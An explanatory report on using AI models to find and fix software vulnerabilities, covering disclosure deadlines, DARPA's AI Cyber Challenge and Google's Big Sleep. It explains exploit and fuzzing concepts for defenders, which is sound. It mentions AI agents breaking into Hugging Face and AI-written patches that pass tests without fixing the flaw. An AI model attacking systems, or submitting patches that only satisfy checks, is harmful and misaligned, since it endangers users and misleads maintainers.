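# Using frontier AI models to find and fix critical software vulnerabilities before such models spread

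## The proposal, and the steps from a flaw to a fix

Almost all software contains mistakes, and some of them let an outsider take over a computer, read private data or shut down a service. Until recently, finding such mistakes in well-tested programs took skilled people a long time. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do much of this work. They can do the same search for anyone with access, whether a company that wants to repair a program or a criminal who wants to break into it.

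The proposal is therefore to use the strongest models to search the software that hospitals, banks and power grids depend on, and to repair the flaws they find before attackers have models as good. In October 2026 OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* described the present as a "defender's window", a limited time to strengthen protections before advanced offensive capabilities become widely available. Otto (2026) reported in *100-plus companies call for ‘global surge’ in AI-powered cyber defense* that more than 100 companies and organisations, including Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, had signed an open letter in August built on the same idea. The letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, asks AI developers to provide model access, money and hands-on help, and asks governments to pay for the defence of essential services that lack staff or budget.

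Besides faulty code, the signatories worry about weak authentication, excessive permissions and badly configured systems. Repairing source code does little about those, so even a complete search of the world's important code would leave attackers some ways in. In *The Defender’s Window*, Greg Brockman gives the example of the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, where the AI agents responsible combined previously unknown flaws with account credentials that had leaked onto the internet.

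Open-source software is the obvious place to start. Anyone may read it, copy it and build it into a product, so nobody needs permission to search it for flaws. Many products copy their code from the same original project, called the upstream project, so a single repair there can reach all of them. The maintainers are also often volunteers with no security staff.

### One memory error, from discovery to repair

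Suppose a small open-source library reads image files, and a web browser, a messaging app and the control software of a hospital scanner each contain a copy of it. An image may include a caption. The library sets aside enough memory for 100 characters and copies the caption into that space without first checking its length. A caption of 4,000 characters would run past the end and overwrite whatever the program had stored next to it.

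The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw that someone can use to make software do what its owner forbids. An image with an overlong caption will usually just crash the program. With more work, an attacker may be able to choose the extra characters so that the program runs the attacker's instructions. A file that does this is called an exploit. A patch is a change to the code that removes the vulnerability, and here it might be one line that rejects any caption longer than 100 characters. The vulnerability is called a zero-day as long as the library's developers have no fix for it, usually because they do not know about the flaw.

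Getting from the faulty line to a safe scanner takes six steps: finding the flaw, checking it, reporting it, fixing it, releasing the fix and installing it. *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, from CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, sets out a similar sequence, but there the software's developers do the checking after they receive the report. When a model produces hundreds of suspected flaws, the finder has to do a first round of checking before reporting them.

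The finder of a flaw may be a hobbyist, a company's security team, a spy agency or a criminal. A late discovery does no harm if nobody hostile has looked in the meantime, but users can't tell whether anyone has.

A model's first output is only a candidate finding, and triage establishes whether it is real, new and serious. For the image library, someone builds a file with a long caption, opens it with the current version and watches what happens in memory. They also search old reports for the same flaw and check whether any product passes images from strangers to this part of the code, since a flaw that no outsider can reach matters much less. The project's maintainer, who decides what changes enter the code, then usually repeats some of this work. False candidates take as long to examine as real ones, so a serious flaw can stay unfixed simply because it is far down the queue.

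Next the finder writes privately to the maintainer. If nobody answers, the finder can turn to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, whose staff try to reach someone responsible, since the flaw can't be fixed until someone who can change the code knows about it. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), a guide from American, Japanese, Dutch and British agencies, suggests that software suppliers acknowledge reports within two or three business days. Finders sometimes delay reports on purpose. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the company does not send a project a large batch of findings without first trying to agree on a pace that its maintainers can sustain. This avoids overloading volunteers but leaves some confirmed flaws unreported for a while.

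The maintainer then writes a patch or reviews one from the finder. Even a one-line patch needs care, because it could break images that worked before, and the same mistake may also be in the code that reads titles and dates. CISA and its partner agencies advise developers to look for similar mistakes elsewhere in the code and to let the finder confirm that the fix works. They also warn that a secret is more likely to leak when many people know it, and the number who know tends to grow during the repair.

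Release happens when the maintainer publishes the corrected version and tells the public that older ones are unsafe. The makers of the browser, the messaging app and the scanner must then each add the new code to their own products and release those. Delay is especially dangerous at this stage because anyone who compares the old and new code can see the added line about captions and work out the flaw. In *Policy and Disclosure*, a statement from Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, Natalie Silvanovich (2026) argues that language models have shortened the work of turning a patch into an exploit so much that defenders may reasonably assume it takes no time, though she calls the assumption imperfect.

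Google's threat analysts counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google*). They attribute the rise more to rapid attacks using high-risk flaws than to a surge in new zero-days. They think attackers may find it easier to have a model study patches and public advisories than to discover flaws themselves, though they don't claim to have shown this.

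In the last step, hospital technicians update the scanner and phone owners update the app. Silvanovich calls the time between a fix's release and its installation the patch gap. Maintainers have little control over this gap, and it limits what any programme to find and fix flaws can achieve.

### Fuzzing, and what a model adds by reading

For years security teams have automated the first step with fuzzing, running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see which make it fail. A fuzzer aimed at the image library would repeatedly alter files until one had a caption long enough to cause a crash. Fuzzing requires no understanding of the code, and each crash comes with the file that caused it, so the team has something definite to check.

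Fuzzing works poorly when the faulty line runs only if several conditions are met. Suppose the library reads captions only in files that declare a rare colour format and contain a correct checksum, a number computed from the rest of the file. Random changes will almost never satisfy both conditions, so a fuzzer could run for years without ever testing the caption code. Someone who reads the code can start from the unsafe copy and work backwards to the kind of file that would reach it.

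In February 2026 Carlini, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic described a language model doing this. They put Claude Opus 4.6 in a simulated computer with debuggers, fuzzers, ordinary programming utilities and current versions of open-source projects. They gave it no special instructions for using the tools and no custom harness (the software usually built around a model to divide its work and check its results). Fuzzers had already run on some of the projects for millions of hours of processor time.

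Three of the flaws it found show different ways of reading:

- In GhostScript, which processes PostScript and PDF files, the model tried fuzzing and then direct inspection, and got nowhere with either. It turned to the project's history, found an earlier security fix, and looked for other places that used the same function but had not received the same protection. One of them was vulnerable.
- In OpenSC, a tool for smart cards, it searched for operations that programmers often misuse and found a run of them with inadequate length checks. Existing fuzzers had seldom reached that line, because so many conditions had to hold first.
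- CGIF, a library for GIF images, relied on the assumption that compressed data is always smaller than the original. That is nearly always true. The model worked out from the compression method itself when it would fail, and built a file that proved it. The researchers note that a fuzzer could have exercised every line and every branch of CGIF and still missed the flaw, which requires a particular sequence of operations.

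Maintainers have since patched all three.

Carlini and colleagues reported more than 500 validated high-severity vulnerabilities in all. They looked for memory corruption, the class of bug that includes the caption error, because crashes and memory-checking tools can confirm it. The model then criticised its own results, removed duplicates and ranked what was left. Human researchers validated each finding in the first round and wrote the patches by hand, and the company brought in outside researchers as the volume grew.

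This is good evidence that the model could find serious flaws that fuzzing had missed. It is weaker evidence about logic errors, such as a login page that doesn't require a password in some unusual case. A program with such an error keeps running normally, so no crash confirms the finding, and a person may have to decide what the owner intended. The 500 findings had been validated, but in February Anthropic had only begun to report them, and the first patches were just arriving.

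### Secrecy with a deadline

Coordinated disclosure is the usual compromise between publishing a flaw at once and keeping it secret for good. The finder tells the developers privately and publishes only after a fix or a set period, commonly 90 days. Immediate publication would reveal the flaw to attackers while users have no fix. But a careless developer could ignore a report that would never become public, so the prospect of publication gives developers a reason to hurry.

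From 2021 until November 2026, Project Zero used a variant called 90+30. Developers had 90 days to produce a patch, and if they met the deadline, the team waited another 30 days for users to install it before publishing the details. Project Zero's *90+30 policy* gives the example of a patch released on day 83, with the details published on day 113. In July 2025, Project Zero added an early notice on trial (Willis, 2025). Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it would publish the names of the developer and the product and the date the 90 days ran out, but keep the flaw itself secret.

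Project Zero and Anthropic announced shorter deadlines within three days of each other in November 2026. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives the reason most directly. The old norms were based on the assumptions that repair moved at human speed and that two parties were unlikely to find the same bug independently. Anthropic believes neither assumption still holds.

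| Finder | Deadline in December 2026 | Announced changes |
|---|---|---|
| Google Project Zero | 90 days | 60 days from February 2, 2027; 30 days from January 3, 2028 |
| Anthropic, high and critical severity | 90 days | 30 days from January 1, 2027 |
| Anthropic, all other flaws | 90 days | 45 days from January 1, 2027 |

The two organisations disagree on some of the reasoning. Anthropic allows more time for less severe flaws. Silvanovich rejects severity as a basis for deadlines because it affects how much harm a flaw can do, not how likely attackers are to find it. Anthropic also generally waits 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details, so that users have time to update. Project Zero has dropped its own 30-day wait. Silvanovich argues that attackers can work out the flaw from the patch almost at once, and that waiting creates a false sense of secrecy. Her argument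 is strong for attackers with a capable model and the patience to use it, but withholding the details for a month may still help against others.

Shorter deadlines also have drawbacks. Developers told Project Zero that a sudden change would expose flaws they were still repairing. They also feared that reports with a deadline would take priority over more serious ones without, and that teams with no hope of meeting the date might stop trying. Project Zero is therefore moving in stages. Some repairs are slow for good reasons, such as when the mistake is in a technical standard that many products follow, and Anthropic says it will negotiate the timetable in such cases. Anthropic has also missed its old 90-day deadline. In November it acknowledged that some high- and critical-severity flaws were still unpublished after that period, and it gave their maintainers another 30 days.

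When a vulnerability becomes public, it normally receives a record in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue. According to the CVE Program's *About CVE*, the catalogue has one record for each publicly disclosed vulnerability, so that people discussing a flaw can be sure they mean the same one. Organisations authorised by the programme, often the software's own makers, assign the CVE numbers.

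The catalogue is growing fast. The security firm VulnCheck counted 100,222 entries for 2026 by November 13, which KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) compares with 48,150 for all of 2025 from the tracking site CVE.ICU. The two trackers count slightly differently, but CVE.ICU's own count for 2026, 97,664 the next morning, is also more than double its 2025 total. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the new entries to searches with AI. The total is a poor measure of danger, however. An entry records a flaw that someone has found and published, often with a fix, so the count can rise while software gets safer. Abdullahi's *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (2026) advises security teams to decide what to patch by looking at which flaws attackers are using and which of their own systems are exposed.

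### Operation Patchlight

The fullest early statement of the proposal is *Operation Patchlight*, an August 2025 essay by Miles Brundage for the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington. Brundage called for a national effort in the United States to find and fix vulnerabilities with AI.

The case for the proposal rests on incentives. An attacker who finds a usable flaw in open-source code can make millions of dollars from a single ransomware attack, in which criminals lock an organisation's data and demand payment. Someone who fixes the same flaw gets almost none of the benefit, which is spread across everyone who uses the code. Each user can also hope that somebody else will look for the bugs. Economists call this a market failure, because users as a group would gain from more spending on security than any one of them has reason to pay for. Brundage cites an assessment that 70% of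 commercially used code derives from open-source libraries, yet Alpha-Omega, an existing programme for securing such code, had historically received low millions of dollars in funding.

This explains reasonably well why code that everyone uses can have so little funding, but it is worse at predicting who will pay to search that code for flaws. Within six months of the essay, Anthropic was searching open-source projects on its own account. AI developers have an obvious private reason to do this, since impressive discoveries advertise their models. Reviewing and merging the resulting patches brings a company much less attention, so the market failure is probably worse for fixing flaws than for finding them.

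The essay's proposal has two parts, "Fix" and "Empower". Under "Fix", the government would persuade AI companies to give maintainers of important projects early access to each new generation of models, free or at low cost, and could offer incentives such as faster approval of data centre sites. Brundage does not expect access to be enough, because many projects have nobody with time to use it. Public and philanthropic money would therefore also pay non-profit groups to choose the most critical code, run expensive searches on it, inspect flaws and patches by hand, and contact the maintainers.

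"Empower" concerns the people who have to install the fixes. A hospital or water plant may have only one administrator to defend it, and software start-ups seldom build for such customers, who are scattered and short of money. Critical updates to hospital equipment take 491 days on average, according to the essay. Brundage wants each of these administrators to have an AI assistant that would propose the changes needed when a patch conflicts with the rest of the system.

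The essay proposes $1.4 billion for open-source code: $100 million in the rest of 2025, $300 million in 2026 and $1 billion in 2027. Another $1 billion in quickly issued grants would go to companies and non-profits building tools for infrastructure defenders, bringing the total to $2.4 billion over three years. Separately, AI companies would promise these defenders at least $1 billion a year in free or discounted use of their models for five years. This would cost the companies less than its face value because they normally sell the service at a profit.

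These are round sums. Brundage says the scheme can grow or shrink, and chose the grant figure partly to attract attention in an industry already full of money. The essay contains no estimate of the cost of securing one project or how many projects the money would cover. Brundage considers a lack of ambition the greatest risk, ahead of technical failure.

### What has to be true for it to work

Money and ambition help only if three assumptions hold. The first is that defenders get the capability far enough ahead of attackers to complete all six steps, because a flaw that maintainers have fixed but users have not yet patched is still open to attack. Suppose attackers obtain an equally good model six months after defenders do. If defenders take two months to find and check a flaw, maintainers take three to fix it and release the patch, and users take four to install it, attackers have three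 months to exploit the flaw. AI developers can create a lead by restricting access, as Anthropic did when it withheld its Project Glasswing model from general release, but they cannot stop others from catching up. Brockman writes that OpenAI began in 2026 by releasing its cyber capabilities only to trusted defenders, and that various companies have since released open-weight models with cyber capabilities, which anyone can download and run.

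The proposal also assumes that findings become fixes quickly. Silvanovich reports that Project Zero now finds several vulnerabilities a week in software where it once found a few a year. Models can also help write patches, and Anthropic includes a suggested patch with its reports where it can. A maintainer still has to decide whether to accept the change and deal with the complaints if it breaks something. If searching becomes ten times faster and reviewing does not, the list of known but unfixed flaws will at first grow, and attackers will have reason to steal it.

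Finally, defenders have to find the flaws that attackers would find. If a large program contains thousands of vulnerabilities and every searcher finds a different few, repairing 500 of them barely hinders an attacker, who may need only one. But if searchers with similar models keep finding the same flaws, each repair removes one that an attacker would have used. Security researchers call it "rediscovery" when someone independently finds a flaw that another searcher has already found. Anthropic says it sees more rediscovery as models improve, but the statement includes no rate. Frequent rediscovery makes repairs more worthwhile, but it also makes delays more dangerous, because an attacker may find the same flaw before the patch is ready. The overlap would also have to be very high to shut attackers out completely. An attacker who would have found 20 usable flaws in a browser still has five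 if defenders have repaired 15 of them.

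## DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, 2023 to 2026

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, a government agency for health research. Each team had to build a cyber reasoning system, a program that finds and patches vulnerabilities without human help. The organisers planted flaws for the systems to find, so they could measure what share of those flaws each system found. It is hard to measure the share found in a real browser because nobody knows how many flaws it contains.

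DARPA had run a similar contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge, from 2014 to 2016, but it used simplified programs on a purpose-built operating system. This time the organisers chose real open-source projects in C and Java, including the network analyser Wireshark, the file-transfer tool curl and healthcare software. They copied each project and inserted new flaws, mostly modelled on old ones, so that no language model could have seen the answers during training. Seven of the 42 teams that entered reached the final. Each finalist received $2 million to improve its system over a year, according to Trail of Bits (2025), a New York security company that finished second.

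### The rules of the final

The scored round began in late June 2025 and lasted about 143 hours. In *ATLANTIS* (2025), Kim, Han and colleagues, members of the winning team, report that each system had a budget of $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for language models, with almost no other internet access. Some tasks allowed 12 hours to search a whole project, and others allowed six hours to find flaws that a recent change had introduced.

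Every scored project came with test drivers, small programs that feed generated inputs to one part of the code. A driver for the image library in the earlier example would open one image file after another. Most came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that fuzzes open-source software continuously. The drivers made the contest easier than ordinary security work because a system did not have to work out how an outsider's data could reach the code.

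Systems could earn points in four ways, as Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) set out in *SoK*, a study of the contest:

- A proof of vulnerability, meaning an input that makes the program fail, earned 1 to 2 points. The image with the overlong caption would count as one.
- A patch that removed the flaw and left the program working earned 3 to 6 points.
- A correct verdict on a bug report from an automated tool earned 0.5 to 1 point. Some of these reports were deliberately false.
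- A bundle, which linked findings about the same flaw, earned up to 7 points if every link was right and cost up to 7 if any was wrong.

These values reflect how much work each submission would save or create for a developer. Late submissions earned as little as half the points of immediate ones. The organisers also reduced a system's score on any task where many of its submissions were wrong. A system that was right 90% of the time lost almost nothing, while one that was right 40% of the time lost 13% of its score.

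In the semifinal, a system could score for a patch only if it had produced its own proof of the flaw. The organisers dropped that rule for the final and tested each patch against the proofs from all seven teams. These changes helped systems that were better at fixing flaws than finding them, and made it easier to catch patches that blocked only one version of an attack.

### From source code to a tested patch

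The winning system, Atlantis, came from Team Atlanta, a group of researchers from Georgia Tech, Samsung and two South Korean universities. Given a C project, Atlantis first compiled several versions of it, including the ordinary program and one that recorded which lines of code each input reached. It then divided its budget among its modules and started fuzzing through each driver. It had about 1,500 processor cores to search a whole project.

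For C code, it ran several fuzzers in parallel, because each does well on different kinds of program, and passed useful inputs between them. Language models helped where random changes stopped making progress. Six of the seven finalists had models write inputs for their fuzzers, usually as short Python scripts that generated them. For the image library, such a script could build a file with the rare colour format and calculate the correct checksum. The fuzzer could then vary the caption in files that the library would accept.

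Atlantis also used concolic execution, which records the conditions a program checks while processing an input, then solves them like equations to find an input that makes the program take a different path.

A second search started from the code. Static analysis, which examines a program without running it, can list every call to a commonly misused function. Model-driven agents read the code around each call and discarded the ones that looked safe. For the rest, they tried to write an input that would reach the call, and then one that would trigger the flaw. Atlantis gave failed inputs to the fuzzers, since a small change to an input that nearly works can cause a crash.

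When an input caused a failure, Atlantis replayed it in a copy of the organisers' environment. If the task concerned a recent change, it also ran the input on the older code, because a crash there meant the change had not introduced the flaw. It then compared stack traces, the lists of functions running when each crash occurred, to avoid repairing the same flaw twice. In the incomplete logs that Kim and colleagues analysed, Atlantis generated 1,003 proofs of vulnerability, of which only 118 passed verification.

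Atlantis had eight patching agents of different designs. An agent received the crash report and the input that caused the crash, searched the source code for the cause and edited the code. The system then checked whether the project still compiled, whether the input still made it fail, and whether the project's own tests passed. If a check failed, the agent got the error message and tried again. Once a patch passed, Atlantis tested it against the other known proofs before submitting it. *PatchIsland*, a paper on this part of the system, reports that it patched 31 of the 43 flaws it was given in the final while running without human help for more than a week.

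### Three ways to use a language model

Trail of Bits' system, Buttercup, split the work into fixed steps and used models only where conventional tools fell short. Models wrote test cases for two standard fuzzers, and four agents in sequence diagnosed a flaw, planned the repair, wrote it and reviewed failed attempts. The team avoided the most expensive reasoning models because it expected cheaper ones to be adequate if each step was simple enough. Buttercup processed three times as much text as Atlantis but cost less in model fees.

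Theori, a company with staff in the United States and South Korea, gave the models more control. A static analysis tool called Infer flagged thousands of possible bugs, and agents reasoned about which were real, as Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) explains. The agents could also check the probability that a model had assigned to its own answer, a measure of confidence that took little computation. Theori's system, RoboDuck, also ran fuzzers, but its design centred on the list of suspected bugs. It would submit patches for flaws it had not managed to trigger, but only after waiting at least 45 minutes and only if its earlier patches had done well.

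| | Team Atlanta | Trail of Bits | Theori |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 43 | 28 | 34 |
| Share of patches that were correct | 84% | 79% | 32% |
| Spending on models | $29,400 | $21,100 | $11,500 |
| Spending on computing | $73,900 | $18,500 | $20,300 |
| Final score | 392.8 | 219.4 | 210.7 |

Theori produced the most proofs for Java flaws and spent the least per point. Before the accuracy penalty, it had about 227 points to Trail of Bits' 220. Theori lost 16 points to the penalty and fell to third, so it won $1.5 million instead of $3 million. Most of its wrong patches came in bursts on one or two tasks, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that it was generating patches in parallel without removing enough duplicates. The penalty therefore doesn't show that model-led systems write worse patches.

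### Why systems failed

Reliability explains most of the gap between first place and the rest. Once compiled, Wireshark's 47 drivers took up about 20 gigabytes each, or about a terabyte in total. Trail of Bits and Theori both stopped gaining points around the time they received Wireshark, most likely because their disks filled up. Lacrosse's system never recovered after the machine that assigned its work ran out of memory. Another team, 42-b3yond-6ug, found 41 planted flaws, almost as many as the winner, but lost most of its patch points to a bug in its code for submitting patches. Even Atlantis failed on every task from one Java project without reporting an error.

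This account has some weight because Zhang and colleagues had the contest's full database and the source code of all seven systems. But they are also insiders, including members of Team Atlanta and two other finalist teams, and staff of Kudu Dynamics, which organised the contest.

The researchers ran their own experiments to find out how hard the planted flaws were to find and fix. Ordinary fuzzing, with up to six hours for each driver, found 34 of the 63 flaws. It found 30 of 40 in C but only 4 of 23 in Java, where inputs often have to follow a strict format. When given the triggering input, a simple patching agent correctly repaired 31 of the 63, and the general coding tool Claude Code repaired 33. The researchers conclude that a system that applied these standard methods reliably throughout the final would have finished in the top three.

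However, the finalists together found 22 flaws that the fuzzing experiment had missed, 15 of them in tasks that pointed to a recent change. Triggering some of these flaws required a valid spreadsheet or PDF file, or text that would match a particular pattern after decoding. Zhang and colleagues credit the language models, because nearly every team had added them to its fuzzers and few had added much else. This inference is reasonable, but nobody has tested it by rerunning the systems without the models.

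Every team missed certain other flaws. Models could not keep track of inputs that had to pass through several steps of encryption and encoding. One driver for PDFBox, a Java library for PDF files, could reach six planted flaws that made the program hang or run out of memory. Once a fuzzer triggered an easy one, it kept triggering that same flaw and never reached those deeper in the code.

### Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

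A patch can pass every automatic check and still be a bad repair. For example, if the image library stopped reading captions, the overlong caption would no longer crash it, and the tests would pass as long as none of the sample images had a caption.

Security experts examined the patches from the laboratory experiment by hand to see how often this happens. Of 53 Claude Code patches that had passed every automatic check, 20 were wrong. The simple agent did worse, with 26 of 57 wrong. Some patches limited how many times an endless loop could run but didn't correct the mistake that made it endless. Others fixed the code where the program crashed but not the cause, which was elsewhere. One patch to an image library gave the edges of pictures the wrong colours, and another patch introduced a memory leak.

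The better contest systems made fewer such mistakes, but 16% of patches from Team Atlanta and 21% from Trail of Bits, the top two systems, were still wrong. Maintainers would therefore still need to review them. The more accurate systems generally tested a patch against several triggering inputs, fuzzed the repaired program or had a model criticise the patch. Shellphish's system fuzzed the repaired program for five minutes before submitting a patch, and all 11 of its patches were correct. The fuzzing probably helped, but the sample is small and the team may have attempted easier repairs.

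### What the final found

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the official results, announced at the DEF CON security conference that August. The seven systems searched 54 million lines of code. Together they found 54 planted flaws and patched 43, submitting patches to the organisers in 45 minutes on average. That time excludes a maintainer's review and any later steps.

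The organisers first said that they had planted 70 flaws. The systems found 54 and patched 43, so *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, a slide deck by Carney, the contest's programme manager, gives the shares as 77% and 61%. On review, the contest's administrator decided that only 63 flaws had been planted, which raised the shares to 86% and 68%, the figures now on DARPA's site. DARPA gives no reason for dropping the other seven. The 68% is a share of all the planted flaws, although DARPA's page in one place describes it as a share of those the systems identified. The systems patched 80% of the flaws they identified.

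In the semifinal a year earlier, the systems had found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%. They did much better in the final, but it used different projects and rules and allowed much more computing, so the improvement doesn't measure progress in the systems alone.

The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, six in C and 12 in Java. They patched 11 of these, all in Java. The maintainers of systemd, a core component of most Linux systems, had independently found and fixed one of the six C flaws, a small case of rediscovery. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws, 12 of them patched. Two of the ten C flaws on their list are buffer overflows, like the caption error. Most of the Java flaws make a program run out of memory or stack space, which usually stops a service without giving an attacker control of it.

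Planted flaws give the organisers a known total and a specific mistake against which to judge each patch. But the 86% score on planted flaws may overstate the share of real flaws that the systems would find. The organisers chose flaws that a driver could reach and that caused a visible failure. Two thirds of the scored tasks gave the system a recent change to inspect, and the changes that contained a planted flaw were at most about 1,400 lines long. A few flaws were backdoors that the organisers had labelled with the word "flag", and the right repair was to delete them. Real flaws in heavily fuzzed projects have already survived years of searching, so they are probably harder to find than most planted ones. The results in C also call for some caution about patches, since the systems repaired many planted flaws there but none of the real ones.

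### What a patch cost

DARPA's news page gives an average cost of about $152 per "competition task". Carney's slides define this as the cost of one success of any of the four kinds, so a correct verdict on a report that the organisers had supplied would count the same as a patch. Right after the figure, the news page makes a comparison with bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay for reports of flaws. A reader could therefore easily mistake the $152 for the cost of finding and fixing a vulnerability.

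The seven teams spent about $359,000 in the final, of which $82,000 went on language models. Dividing this by different results gives very different prices:

| Measure | Cost | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA's figure | $152 | One successful proof, patch, verdict or bundle |
| $359,000 ÷ 54 | about $6,600 | All teams' spending for each planted flaw that at least one of them found |
| $359,000 ÷ 43 | about $8,300 | All teams' spending for each planted flaw that at least one of them patched |
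| $39,600 ÷ 19 | about $2,100 | Trail of Bits' spending for each of its successful patches |

The $8,300 figure is high for a single system because it includes seven teams' spending on finding many of the same flaws, as well as money wasted by unreliable systems. The Trail of Bits figure is closer to the cost of running one good system.

The $152 figure is also hard to reproduce, since it implies about 2,360 successes. After removing duplicates, Zhang and colleagues count about 590 submissions of all four kinds, including incorrect ones. Dividing the same total cost by that number gives an average of about $610. DARPA may have counted duplicates as successes, since Lacrosse's system alone produced more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw.

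None of these figures include the human work involved. The finalists received a total of $14 million for a year of development, and engineers had prepared the projects and drivers in advance.

### After the contest

DARPA and ARPA-H set aside another $1.4 million for finalists that used their systems on important real software. Each team could earn up to $200,000, in steps of $10,000, according to the podcast episode DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025). Cybersecurity Dive reported that by the time this phase ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database SQLite. The agencies paid $830,000.

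That is exactly $10,000 per vulnerability. It is a reward, not a cost, but it suggests how much the agencies valued a useful result in real software. The 83 vulnerabilities are those the teams found, and the report has no figure for how many of them maintainers had fixed. DARPA tracked how the teams dealt with maintainers, which the contest had not tested.

The teams have kept finding flaws since March. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Team Atlanta found some in U-Boot, a program that starts many small devices, and in widely used Apache libraries. 42-b3yond-6ug found flaws in the Linux kernel that could have let attackers cripple devices common in critical infrastructure. Theori turned its system into a commercial product called Xint and has used it to find flaws in Python, several major databases and the core of Apple's operating systems. Trail of Bits has focused on open-source software,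 and later worked with OpenAI to send finished fixes to maintainers.

The systems needed changes before they were much use outside the contest. They had to write reports for people and accept projects without prepared drivers. All seven are now open source, but most were built for large cloud clusters and budgets of hundreds of dollars per task. Trail of Bits released a version of Buttercup that runs on a laptop, and researchers at Georgia Tech started OSS-CRS, a project to make the systems easier to run and combine.

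Newer general-purpose models may make some of this machinery unnecessary. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) tested ten combinations of coding tools and recent models on 63 crashes from the final. Zhang and colleagues, some of whom belong to the same team, call the results of such work striking. They expect stronger models to allow simpler systems, but still see a need for fuzzers and other conventional tools because models hallucinate and give different answers to the same question. Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits warns that a company could spend $50,000 or more searching its code with Claude and get little useful information. However, his company builds a competing tool and gave no direct comparison.

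Infrastructure operators have been slow to adopt the systems. Tyler Nighswander of Theori said in 2026 that the company had signed agreements with fewer than five operators. Some did not understand how the tools would work on their equipment, some thought their own security staff were enough, and others wanted help but could not get permission. Many can still benefit indirectly from repairs to the open-source components in their equipment.

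Medical devices have been the most successful exception. Trail of Bits is working with the US health department to find flaws in them, and its engineer Michael Brown says the project has fixed many vulnerabilities by working closely with hospitals and their suppliers. The company had to build an entirely new system because the software in these devices usually comes only as compiled machine code, which is much harder for language models to read than the source code they had in the contest.

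## Google's Big Sleep and CodeMender

Google was developing its own agents while DARPA's finalists were building theirs. Big Sleep looks for vulnerabilities, and CodeMender mainly repairs them. No competition organiser has scored either agent against a known set of flaws, and most of the evidence about them comes from Google's announcements.

Big Sleep grew out of Naptime, a 2024 Project Zero experiment that gave a language model some of a security researcher's tools. Project Zero developed it further with Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. The model can browse a program's source code, write test inputs and run the program on them. It can also use a debugger, a tool that pauses a program and shows what is in its memory.

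### Starting from an old flaw

Big Sleep first used variant analysis, which means searching for flaws similar to one that developers have already fixed. For example, if they fixed a missing length check for captions, the same check might be missing for titles. Google Project Zero chose this method partly because attackers kept exploiting variants of previously patched flaws. It also suited the models of the time, because an old flaw gave them a specific theory to test.

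The researchers chose SQLite, a widely used open-source database engine, for their first large trial. Team Atlanta had found a flaw in it during DARPA's 2024 contest, and the researchers wanted to see whether their agent could find a more serious one. They collected recent changes to SQLite's code and discarded the trivial ones. They then gave the agent each remaining change, along with the developer's explanation of it, and asked whether the current code still contained related problems.

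In the successful run, the agent suspected a mistake in how SQLite handled certain search conditions. Its first test failed because it needed an extension missing from the researchers' copy of SQLite. The agent then searched for a built-in feature that would reach the same code, wrote a new query and crashed the program. The mistake that caused the crash was slightly different from the one the agent had suspected, and only loosely related to the change it had started from. The agent's explanations had been vague before the crash, but afterward it identified the cause and wrote a report that was almost ready to send.

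SQLite numbers a table's columns from zero and uses -1 as a special value for the row number. One function treated -1 as an ordinary column number and wrote to memory just before the space set aside for its data. In the researchers' test version, a debugging check stopped the program at that point. Ordinary releases lack this check, and the researchers thought an attacker could probably have exploited the error in them.

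Google reported the vulnerability in early October 2024, and SQLite's developers fixed it the same day. The vulnerability had not yet appeared in an official release, so users did not have to install an update.

The flaw was recent, and fuzzers had missed it mainly because of how people had set them up. OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service, tested SQLite without the extension that contained the faulty function. Another set-up used a version of the function from before the mistake. A third could have reached the flaw, but few people seem to have used it. The researchers then ran AFL, a standard fuzzer, on the right program for 150 hours of processor time, with the necessary keywords among its starting examples, but it still did not find the flaw. AFL favours inputs that reach new parts of the code, which did little to lead it to this flaw, and most random changes to a database query produce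 text that SQLite rejects as invalid.

Google Project Zero acknowledged that AFL is not the best tool for database queries, and thought a fuzzer designed for a particular program would probably find vulnerabilities at least as well as Big Sleep. It did not say how many changes the agent examined before one led to a flaw, so the cost of the discovery is unknown.

### A flaw that attackers may already have had

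In July 2025 Google announced another SQLite case, CVE-2025-6965. According to a spokesperson quoted in The Record's *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*, Google's threat analysts had found signs that attackers were preparing to use a zero-day, but could not tell which flaw it was. They passed the evidence to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to find the flaw. Joyce (2025) writes in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* that a person would have had to compare two versions of the source code by hand, so the agent probably made such a comparison. Walker (2025) writes in *A summer of security* that this was probably the first time an AI agent directly foiled an attempt to exploit a vulnerability.

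The flaw is easy to confirm. In some queries, SQLite stored a column's position as a 16-bit number, which cannot exceed 32,767. With more columns than that, the number became negative, and SQLite used it to access memory outside the intended space. Coopersmith (2025) reproduces Google's timeline in *SQLite*, a message to a public security mailing list. According to that timeline, Google reported the flaw on June 28, the developers fixed it on June 30, and Google published the details on August 25. SQLite dates the corrected release June 28, so one of the dates is slightly wrong, but the developers fixed the flaw quickly either way.

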